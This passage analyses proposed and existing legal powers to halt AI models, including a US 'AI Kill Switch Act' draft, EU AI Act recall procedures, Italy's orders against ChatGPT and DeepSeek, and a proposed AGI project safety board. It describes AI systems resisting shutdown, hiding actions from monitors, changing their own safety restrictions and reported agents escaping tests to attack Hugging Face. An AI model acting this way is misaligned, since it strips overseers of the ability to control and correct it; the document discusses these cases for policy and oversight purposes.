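The bill also describes a graduated framework in which the response depends on how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow the model's responses, limit who can use it or give it less computing power. It could disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

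The sponsors say in their press release that the bill would establish this framework, but under the draft the secretary need only "consider" requiring it. CISA could write a rule that covers the four basic abilities and leaves out throttling and backups. The draft does not define "shut down", so it is unclear whether an order could end a system's use permanently. None of the listed measures mentions training.

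CISA's binding rule is due 90 days after the bill becomes law, but its voluntary standards on how to shut down a system are not due until 180 days after, so companies would have to be ready before they had that guidance. The draft also does not require companies to hold drills, so the first real test of a company's shutdown system could be an emergency.

### Four kinds of incident

The secretary could issue an order only after one of these had happened outside a test:

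- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

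The draft gives four examples of a loss of control: a system disobeys instructions where the stakes are high, such as in critical infrastructure; changes its own operating rules or safety restrictions without permission; undermines a monitor or shutdown mechanism; or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the item about deaths and damage requires harm to have occurred, so the secretary could often act on a warning sign. But the definition of a loss of control has no minimum level of seriousness. If a coding agent edits a settings file to give itself a permission that nobody approved, it has arguably changed its operating rules. The company would have to report this, and the secretary could legally issue an order in response, provided the order was proportionate.

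Concealment is also hard to prove, because an investigator would need to tell whether a model hid something or merely failed to mention it. The best evidence might be the model's written reasoning, which can be hard to monitor, as with Astra.

The list is much weaker on misuse by people. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the attack would probably be a covered incident only if it killed ten people or did $100 million of damage, because the other three items concern the system's own behaviour. For the same reason, a person's theft of a model's weights would not count.

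### From determination to court

An order under the US House of Representatives draft would go through seven steps.

1. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the weights and operating records, tells users how the order might affect them and confirms that it has complied.
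4. CISA checks this through an audit, the system's operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The secretary also reports to Congress on the incident and the order.
5. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
6. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
7. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC to review the order if it files within 60 days of the order.

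If the secretary issued an order on 1 March, the company would have until 3 March to petition and would get an answer by 8 March. It would have until 30 April to go to court, but the court would have no deadline for a decision. Anthropic had no such timetable during the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline.

The procedure gives the company little protection before the stop. The secretary must consult two other officials but does not need their agreement. The draft does not entitle the company to a hearing or written evidence, and it sets no deadline for the report to Congress. These gaps are easier to defend while an agent is still causing damage than a week after the incident has ended.

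More seriously, the draft omits any procedure for restarting. An order has no expiry date, and the secretary does not have to state what the company must fix. A company that repaired the fault in the second week would have missed the 48-hour deadline for a petition. It could ask a court whether the original order was lawful, but it would have no defined way to show that circumstances had changed.

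After a hearing, the secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher figure is about a ninth of the roughly $180 million a day that Anthropic would lose if it stopped all sales, so a company that cared only about money might prefer the fine. The secretary could also refer the matter to the attorney general, who could ask a judge to enforce the order, and this is a stronger threat than the fine.

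An exception for technical defects could also undermine the whole bill. A company is not in violation if a technical defect caused the failure to comply and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. As worded, the exception covers emergency orders as well as routine duties, so a company whose shutdown system failed during a crisis could take four weeks to repair it without penalty. Congress could easily limit the exception to paperwork and routine maintenance.

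### An agent that escapes from a test

The draft leaves unclear whether it would cover an unreleased model that breaks into another firm's systems while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, so the secretary could argue that the exclusion ended when the model left that environment. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and the company could reply that its evaluation was still running. Broadband Breakfast noted that OpenAI described the July attack as happening during an internal evaluation.

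The company could also argue that the bill did not apply to the model, because it had not offered the model to third parties or earned anything from it. The secretary's best answer would be that OpenAI falls under the bill because of its other models. The duty to maintain a shutdown ability covers "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include a model that only employees use. Both arguments are plausible, and a court would have to choose between them, probably long after the emergency.

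It is also unclear whether the agents' behavior counts as a loss of control under the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the system did what it was directed to do. If he is right, the goal may have been intended. However, OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave their test environment, so the secretary could point to the safety restrictions they got around.

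Without the exclusion for testing, a company would have to report every case in which testers deliberately provoked bad behaviour, and might test less as a result. A narrower exclusion, covering only behaviour that stays inside the test environment, would also avoid this. The secretary could not make this change by rule, because the secretary may update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems but not of covered incidents.

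### A dangerous model with no incident yet

If government testers found that a public model could break into power companies' networks, but nobody had used it to do so, the secretary could not order a stop. The power to issue an order begins when a covered incident "has occurred". The draft refers to "credible risk" only when it describes the abilities that a company might have to maintain.

Lieu has described a broader power than the draft provides. In an August interview with CNBC, which his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the government must be able to shut down a completed model that "might have some sort of really bad catastrophic risk".

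The bill would not have covered Fable 5 because, on the public evidence, the bypass that Amazon found was not a covered incident. Even if Congress had passed the bill in the spring, the Commerce Department would still have had to rely on export-control law.

Requiring an incident prevents officials from stopping a model on a weak prediction, and it would have prevented what looks like a mistaken stop of Fable 5. But like the Atlantic Council's proposed harm requirement, it would force the secretary to wait until misuse had done serious damage. Congress could allow a brief, limited order, such as a five-day restriction on one capability, based on written evidence of imminent harm, and still require an incident for anything longer.

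### A model with published weights

Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written does not cover models with published weights, but he did not rule out including them later in an alert system.

The exclusion has some gaps. A company that published a model's weights but also ran the model for customers could meet both the revenue and access tests, and the secretary could then order it to close its own service. A large cloud company that hosted someone else's published model might also qualify if it earned enough from the model.

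The secretary could also expand the definitions, since how companies release weights is one of the factors to consider. But no definition would enable a developer to shut down other people's copies. A rule that required developers to be able to do so would in effect ban them from publishing the weights of covered models. Congress should decide openly whether to impose such a ban, because it would do a lot of harm to researchers and smaller companies.

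### A switch in political hands

Many objections to the bill concern who would control the power. Thierer calls it "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", especially because AI systems carry information and speech. Reason compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly over fears that it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object more broadly that lawmakers have left it unclear who would act, what they would stop and when stopping it would be justified.

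The bill addresses part of this by naming the official who acts and listing the incidents that permit an order. It also requires proportionality, a report to Congress and access to a court. Lieu says he wants the government to have a "clear authority and process". He can also point out that the government has already stopped a frontier model without a clear authority and process. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the Fable 5 order revealed enormous power and no coherent legal framework for using it.

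This is a good reply to people who think rejecting the bill would keep the government from shutting down AI models. But the bill would add a new power without removing the old one, so a president who wanted to punish a company and could not find a covered incident could still use export controls. The new safeguards are also weaker than they first appear, because all three officials involved serve under the president and the first appeal goes back to the secretary who issued the order. If Congress wants the bill to prevent abuse, it should also limit when the government can use export controls to stop models already in service.

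### Broken services and stolen switches

Stopping an AI system could hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, raised this concern about a similar Senate bill when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown abilities. Its graduated framework also includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

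Those clauses apply to the preparations, not the order itself. The secretary must match an order to the incident, but the draft does not require an estimate of the damage the order would do. A hospital would receive notice only after the secretary issued the order. An amendment could require the secretary to consider the damage each order would do, and require companies to tell essential services in advance which backup they would use.

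Attackers might also try to take over the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a required switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and favours better testing, security and resilience. Before the bill, backers of a proposal for chip licences, which Slashdot summarised in 2024, warned that criminals might exploit the mechanism if engineers implemented it badly.

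The House bill avoids the most obvious version of this danger. The company would carry out any order itself, and the department would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. An attacker therefore could not shut down every company's models by breaking into one government system. Developers can already turn off their own models, so some shutdown controls that an attacker could target exist without the bill.

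Forged orders could still be a problem because the draft has no procedure for verifying an order. Officials first told Anthropic by telephone to withdraw its models, and a company facing fines of $20 million a day would have little time to check whether a caller was genuine. CISA could solve this easily by agreeing with each company on named contacts and a secure channel.

### False assurance and the cost to innovation

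Thierer also worries that the bill would weaken companies' incentive to compete on safety. He expects them to meet only the government's minimum requirements, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". He thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately.

He is probably right about the speed. A company has 15 days to report an incident, and the secretary then has to consult two colleagues. But automatic monitors and the company's own staff can respond faster, and the duty to maintain a shutdown ability would help them. The argument about minimum standards is weaker. Without a law, companies don't have to meet even a minimum standard, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI noted in support of the bill. False assurance is a greater danger if officials treat an untested shutdown system as proof that they could stop a model. Regular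 drills would reduce that danger more than a larger fine.

Critics also fear that the bill would slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on. Lieu replied on CNBC that it would not slow model development, and compared it to crash testing for cars. The comparison overstates what the bill does, since carmakers can test a design before they sell it and the draft requires no safety test before release. His main point still holds, because the largest developers already have most of the required abilities. An order could impose large costs, but routine compliance probably would not. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

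### The rival proposals

Other American measures differ mainly in who would decide to stop a system and how early.

| Measure | Who would decide on a stop | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Before the House, with revisions under discussion |
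| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | When the company chooses | Fast-track attempt blocked in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the law itself | At once, until a new federal agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |
| White House accord | The company | When the company chooses | Signed in September; voluntary |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the most important alternative. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That wording would cover unreleased models, and the secretary could act before an incident occurred. The bill would also provide better information through audits, ongoing safety assessments and incident reports.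 WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a new under secretary could license independent organisations to assess companies.

Acting earlier makes a false stop more likely, because an official has to predict a catastrophe instead of responding to an event. The word "imminent" reduces that risk, but it could also exclude a model whose danger is serious but months away. The two bills would work better combined than either would alone, because the FRONTIER Act has wider reach and better sources of information, while the AI Kill Switch Act has graduated measures, set deadlines for appeals and a duty to preserve weights.

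The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state law may be the greatest obstacle to combining the proposals. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing certain new obligations on AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep laws with stronger protections. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevented states from going beyond federal standards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

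Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would avoid political misuse by leaving the switch with companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models sold in the United States to have one. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, which requires every senator's consent, but Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Kennedy's bill would guarantee that a company could stop a model but would not create an oversight body, so the managers who earn money from the model would still decide whether to use the button.

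Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal agency to protect the public. These restrictions would not depend on anyone noticing that a particular model had failed. But they would stop a great deal of harmless work, and Congress might take years to create the agency.

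In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). His order of 18 September 2026 reopens the question by having experts study a kill switch, but it gives no state official the power to use one.

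The White House accord is already in effect but is the weakest of these measures. President Trump signed it in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Even if an auditor found a dangerous fault, the accord would not let the auditor or the government force the company to stop.

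### Prospects in the new Congress

Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not become law by then, he will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position to promote it because in November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership.

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need Republican votes, since most Senate bills require 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry. The AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican co-author, which should help, but the Associated Press reported on 4 December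 that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas to include in a final law.

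## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require the developer of a frontier model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission this power, which took effect on 2 August 2026, while the American bills were still proposals. The Act sets out what the Commission must show and how a company can respond. But by early December the Commission had only asked questions about the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Italy's privacy regulator moved much faster against ChatGPT in 2023, using a different law.

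The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. The Commission supervises the developers of these models through its AI Office. A system is a product that people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most systems, and the strictest rules apply to those the Act classes as high-risk.

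### The steps toward a recall

The Commission's strongest powers concern models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

| Step | Legal test | What the provider can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel, a group of independent experts, suspects a concrete risk at EU level or thinks a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | Nothing yet, since an alert imposes no duty |
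| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Whether the information is necessary for that purpose |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | The reasons for demanding access to the model |
| Measures, including a recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The grounds for the measure and whether it is proportionate |
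| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules, or disobeyed a request or measure, intentionally or negligently | The Commission's preliminary findings, then the fine itself in court |

The Commission can request information without waiting for an alert. To evaluate a model, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers adequate commitments during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

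The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The next item, which covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, does not mention an evaluation. A literal reading would let the Commission request a recall on less evidence than it needs to request a better safeguard. A court would probably not accept this, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a recall usually costs a company far more than a safeguard.

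*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described these powers when they took effect. The Commission "requests" a measure and the provider has to carry it out; the Commission cannot block a model by itself. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

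Providers also have the procedural rights that EU product-safety law gives manufacturers, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also ask the EU's courts to annul the measure, but this does not automatically suspend it, so the provider would have to request a suspension separately.

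### High-risk systems and the postponed stop button

High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or something similar to bring them to a halt "in a safe state". Simply switching off some systems, such as software that controls a patient's breathing machine, could do more harm.

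Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

Under Article 79, a national authority can investigate a system that appears to pose such a risk. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. The European Commission's *Article 83* summary describes a narrower power to restrict or recall a high-risk system if the provider does not fix formal failings, such as missing documents.

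The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, delays the rules on classifying high-risk systems, designing them and correcting their faults. The rules will now apply to sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time.

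| Rule | Postponed? |
|---|---|
| Stop function for human overseers (Article 14) | Yes, to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Provider's duty to correct, disable or withdraw (Article 20) | Yes, to the same dates |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Not among the postponed rules |
| National authorities' power to restrict or recall (Article 79) | Not among the postponed rules |
| The Commission's powers over general-purpose models | No; in force since 2 August 2026 |

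The EU did not postpone the rules on incident reports and national authorities' powers, but they will have limited effect for now. A provider can hardly report incidents involving "high-risk" systems before the rules that define those systems apply. An authority can still act against a system that breaks a rule already in force, such as the ban on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways. But it cannot yet find that a hiring program breaks the Act by giving people no way to stop it.

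A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies therefore have some reason to release a system before the rules apply and avoid significant changes to its design afterwards.

### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the definition as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

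- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation into the causes. This could delay a reset, because the provider would first have to report the incident or keep an untouched copy of the system.

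The EU's threshold for harm is much lower than that of the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires ten deaths or $100 million of damage. If the families suing OpenAI are right that GPT-4o contributed to suicides, each death would fit the EU's definition. An agent that hides its actions from a monitor without hurting anyone would not, though the American bill would cover it. The Hugging Face attack would meet the EU's definition if, for example, it seriously harmed property or breached data-protection rules.

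Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, although the Act defines a serious incident only in relation to AI systems, not models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, helps fill this gap. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

### Recalling a hosted model and a published one

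The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market while it is in the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. These definitions come from laws on physical products, which a manufacturer can collect from shops and customers.

If the Commission used these powers on a model that runs on its developer's servers, a withdrawal would stop new European customers from getting access, and a recall would also cut off existing ones. A restriction could be narrower, such as disabling the model's hacking abilities or limiting access to approved organisations. The developer would also have to make sure that cloud companies reselling the model applied the same measure.

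Unlike the order against Claude Fable 5, such an order would not have to affect the rest of the world, because a developer can block users by country more easily than by nationality. Some Europeans would get around a block with software that hides their location. A developer could also keep using the model internally in the United States, where an order about the European market would not apply.

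A developer ordered to recall downloaded weights could do little more than stop offering the download and warn users, because it cannot disable other people's copies. National authorities might act against individual companies that build products on the model, but they would first have to find them. The July amendments seem to reflect this limit in their ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without consent. Under the ban, a provider that keeps control of its system through a website is expected to do more monitoring than one that has published its system openly.

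The amendments also give the AI Office exclusive authority over most products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. For these products, the office has the powers of a national authority and can use the corrective measures in EU product-safety law. These include setting conditions that a product must meet before it may be sold and "rendering it inoperable", which could amount to decommissioning. The office can also enter a company's premises in the EU and order the company to keep data.

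If a company disobeys, the office can fine it up to 5 percent of its average daily income for each day of delay. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, the maximum would be roughly $9 million a day, although the law bases the limit on the previous year's income. The Act provides no similar daily penalty for refusing to withdraw a model. But the office would need to suspect a breach of the rules on systems, and few of those rules apply to an ordinary chatbot. A dangerous ability in the underlying model would usually fall under the slower procedure for models.

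### Information requests and a possible formal case

The AI Office began using its new powers in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late for the first batch, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on the requests on 26 August. More than 30 companies received requests, which covered security, outside testing, the monitoring of models in use, and training data.

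Legal commentators disagree about whether these requests were binding. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler says that the office titled them "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the amended Act uses that phrase for a request that a company may ignore, though any answer it gives must be accurate. The article on models does not include this optional kind of request. It requires the provider to supply the information, and the Act allows a fine for refusing. The requests to model developers were therefore probably binding despite their title.

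In October the office turned to the AI agents that had escaped that summer. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, met the scientific panel on 9 October. The following week she confirmed that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found the documents the companies shared voluntarily insufficient.

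The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether this exclusion covers an agent that breaks out of its test. A Commission official told the press that the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

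The official's reading makes practical sense, but the text doesn't say that an accident ends the exclusion. The Act covers "testing in real world conditions", but it defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and attacking Hugging Face was not the agents' intended purpose. The Commission's better argument is the duty to reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's *development*, which suggests that a company with powerful models on the European market cannot ignore the dangers it creates while building them. The exclusion also doesn't cover tests of a model that the company had already released.

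Even if the Commission is right, recalling ChatGPT from the European market would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running in OpenAI's research clusters. The Commission would have needed OpenAI to isolate its tests better or suspend them. It could request either as a measure against systemic risk, but only after an evaluation.

In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the EU to be ready to use every step up to removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to verify companies' claims itself, because the strictest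 duties depend on what developers declare about their own models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four and a half months after OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, there was still no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model for an evaluation or requested a restriction.

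The EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images also took effect that month, on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Officials enforcing the ban have to show what a system produces, which is much easier than showing that a model could someday cause a catastrophe.

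### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to stop ChatGPT in the country in 2023. The regulation allows an authority to limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante's order of 30 March applied immediately, before OpenAI had a hearing, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day.

The Garante gave several grounds for its order. OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms barred children under 13. Ten days before the order, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

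On 11 April the Garante set its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had until the end of the month to do most of what it asked, which included:

- explaining how it used personal data
- letting people object to its use in training
- letting them ask for false information about themselves to be corrected or deleted
- asking Italian users to confirm their age

OpenAI had more time to introduce a proper age check and run a public information campaign. It met enough of the conditions to reopen ChatGPT on 28 April, after four weeks offline.

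The Garante could act within days because it only had to show that OpenAI was probably mishandling personal data, not that ChatGPT was dangerous. Its conditions for ChatGPT's return were specific enough for both sides to check, unlike the terms on which the US government released Fable 5. But the conditions mostly concerned notices, forms and users' rights. ChatGPT came back with the same underlying models, and it could still make false statements about people. The order therefore offers little guidance on how a regulator should decide whether to restart a model with a dangerous ability.

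### DeepSeek and the limits of a national order

The Garante acted again in January 2025, this time against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

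DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before, but according to press reports at the time, people could still reach the website. The Garante had no simple way to compel a company that denied its authority and had no office in Italy. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted to keep its Italian customers and had cooperated.

DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, so an Italian business could still run one on its own computers without sending DeepSeek any data. The order did not forbid this. That may have been a good outcome for people worried about their privacy, but the order would have achieved almost nothing if the concern had been that the model could help someone make a weapon.

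### What the procedure costs in time

The AI Act gives a company much better protection than Anthropic had when the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off Fable 5. Under the Act, regulators would have had to state their grounds for a similar order, and Anthropic could have challenged it in an EU court. Anthropic would ordinarily also have had ten working days to reply first. Counted from 12 June, that period would have ended on 26 June, so Fable 5 would have stayed online for most of the 19 days it was unavailable. A hearing might have prevented the shutdown altogether if the bypass was minor, as it seems to have been. But the delay would also have given attackers two more weeks to use a serious bypass.

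Gathering evidence delays the Commission more than the right to be heard does, since the Commission can skip the hearing in an emergency. Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the spring of 2026. These staff depend on developers for much of what they know, though the office can use the Commission's powers to make developers tell it when they are building one of the most advanced models.

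Political pressure may also slow the Commission. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal cases could increase tensions with Washington. European businesses would lose access to a recalled model while their American competitors kept it. The Commission would not directly bear the losses from a stop, but it has strong reasons to be sure of its evidence before requesting one.

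The EU could shorten the delay without giving up the procedure. Its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, lets the Commission order interim measures when users face an urgent risk of serious damage. The AI Act has no equivalent for models. Lawmakers could add one that let the Commission restrict a model for perhaps two weeks, based on written evidence, and required an evaluation before any extension. The Commission would still have to defend its reasons in court, but it could limit the damage while it investigated.

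They should also say how a withdrawn model can return, so that the company knows what it has to prove and can start fixing the fault on the first day. Article 93 sets no conditions for a model's return and no date by which the Commission must review its decision. The Garante's list of conditions for ChatGPT would be a useful example if tests of the model's dangerous abilities replaced most of the privacy notices.

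## Proposals for a public board or international body with power to halt

An EU order about the European market would not stop a company from training a more powerful model in the United States. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give a public body power over training itself. One would put a US government AI project under a board of experts. Another would have the United States and China halt the training of more powerful models everywhere. The third, from OpenAI's leaders, calls for an international body that could slow development. None of these bodies exists, and OpenAI's leaders have given few details of theirs.

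### A national project under a binding board

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the US government takes over AGI development and runs it as a single project. She takes no position on whether it should. The government might do this by claiming the necessary computing power under the Defense Production Act, which would in effect prevent companies from training their own frontier models.

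Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts to decide whether the AI project could train a large model with more computing power than before, and whether staff could use a finished model for particular kinds of research. One precedent for choosing the experts is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department may reject that board's recommendations, but the AI project would have to obey its own board.

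Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run by going to one designated colleague, who could carry out the halt without anyone else's permission. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official a few hours later, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume training. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with the cable that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

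The president could also order an immediate halt, for example if an adversary became alarmed at the project's progress. For security, the data centres would have no outside network connection, so nobody could switch them off remotely. The order would go through the same designated colleague.

Even if nobody raised an alarm, the project would have to stop at set checkpoints: before training, after the first main stage of training, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough for the project to continue. The project could continue, or restart after a pause, only if a supermajority of the board accepted the safety case. The people who want to continue would therefore have the burden of proof,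 whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the government must first show that an incident has occurred. Hastings-Woodhouse says that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

The plan also gives the board several sources of information. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Urgent warnings would go through a system like the one US agencies use for critical intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could remain anonymous while a representative argued the case. Similar channels might have helped OpenAI act on its early warnings before the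 Hugging Face attack.

### A company that governments could buy into

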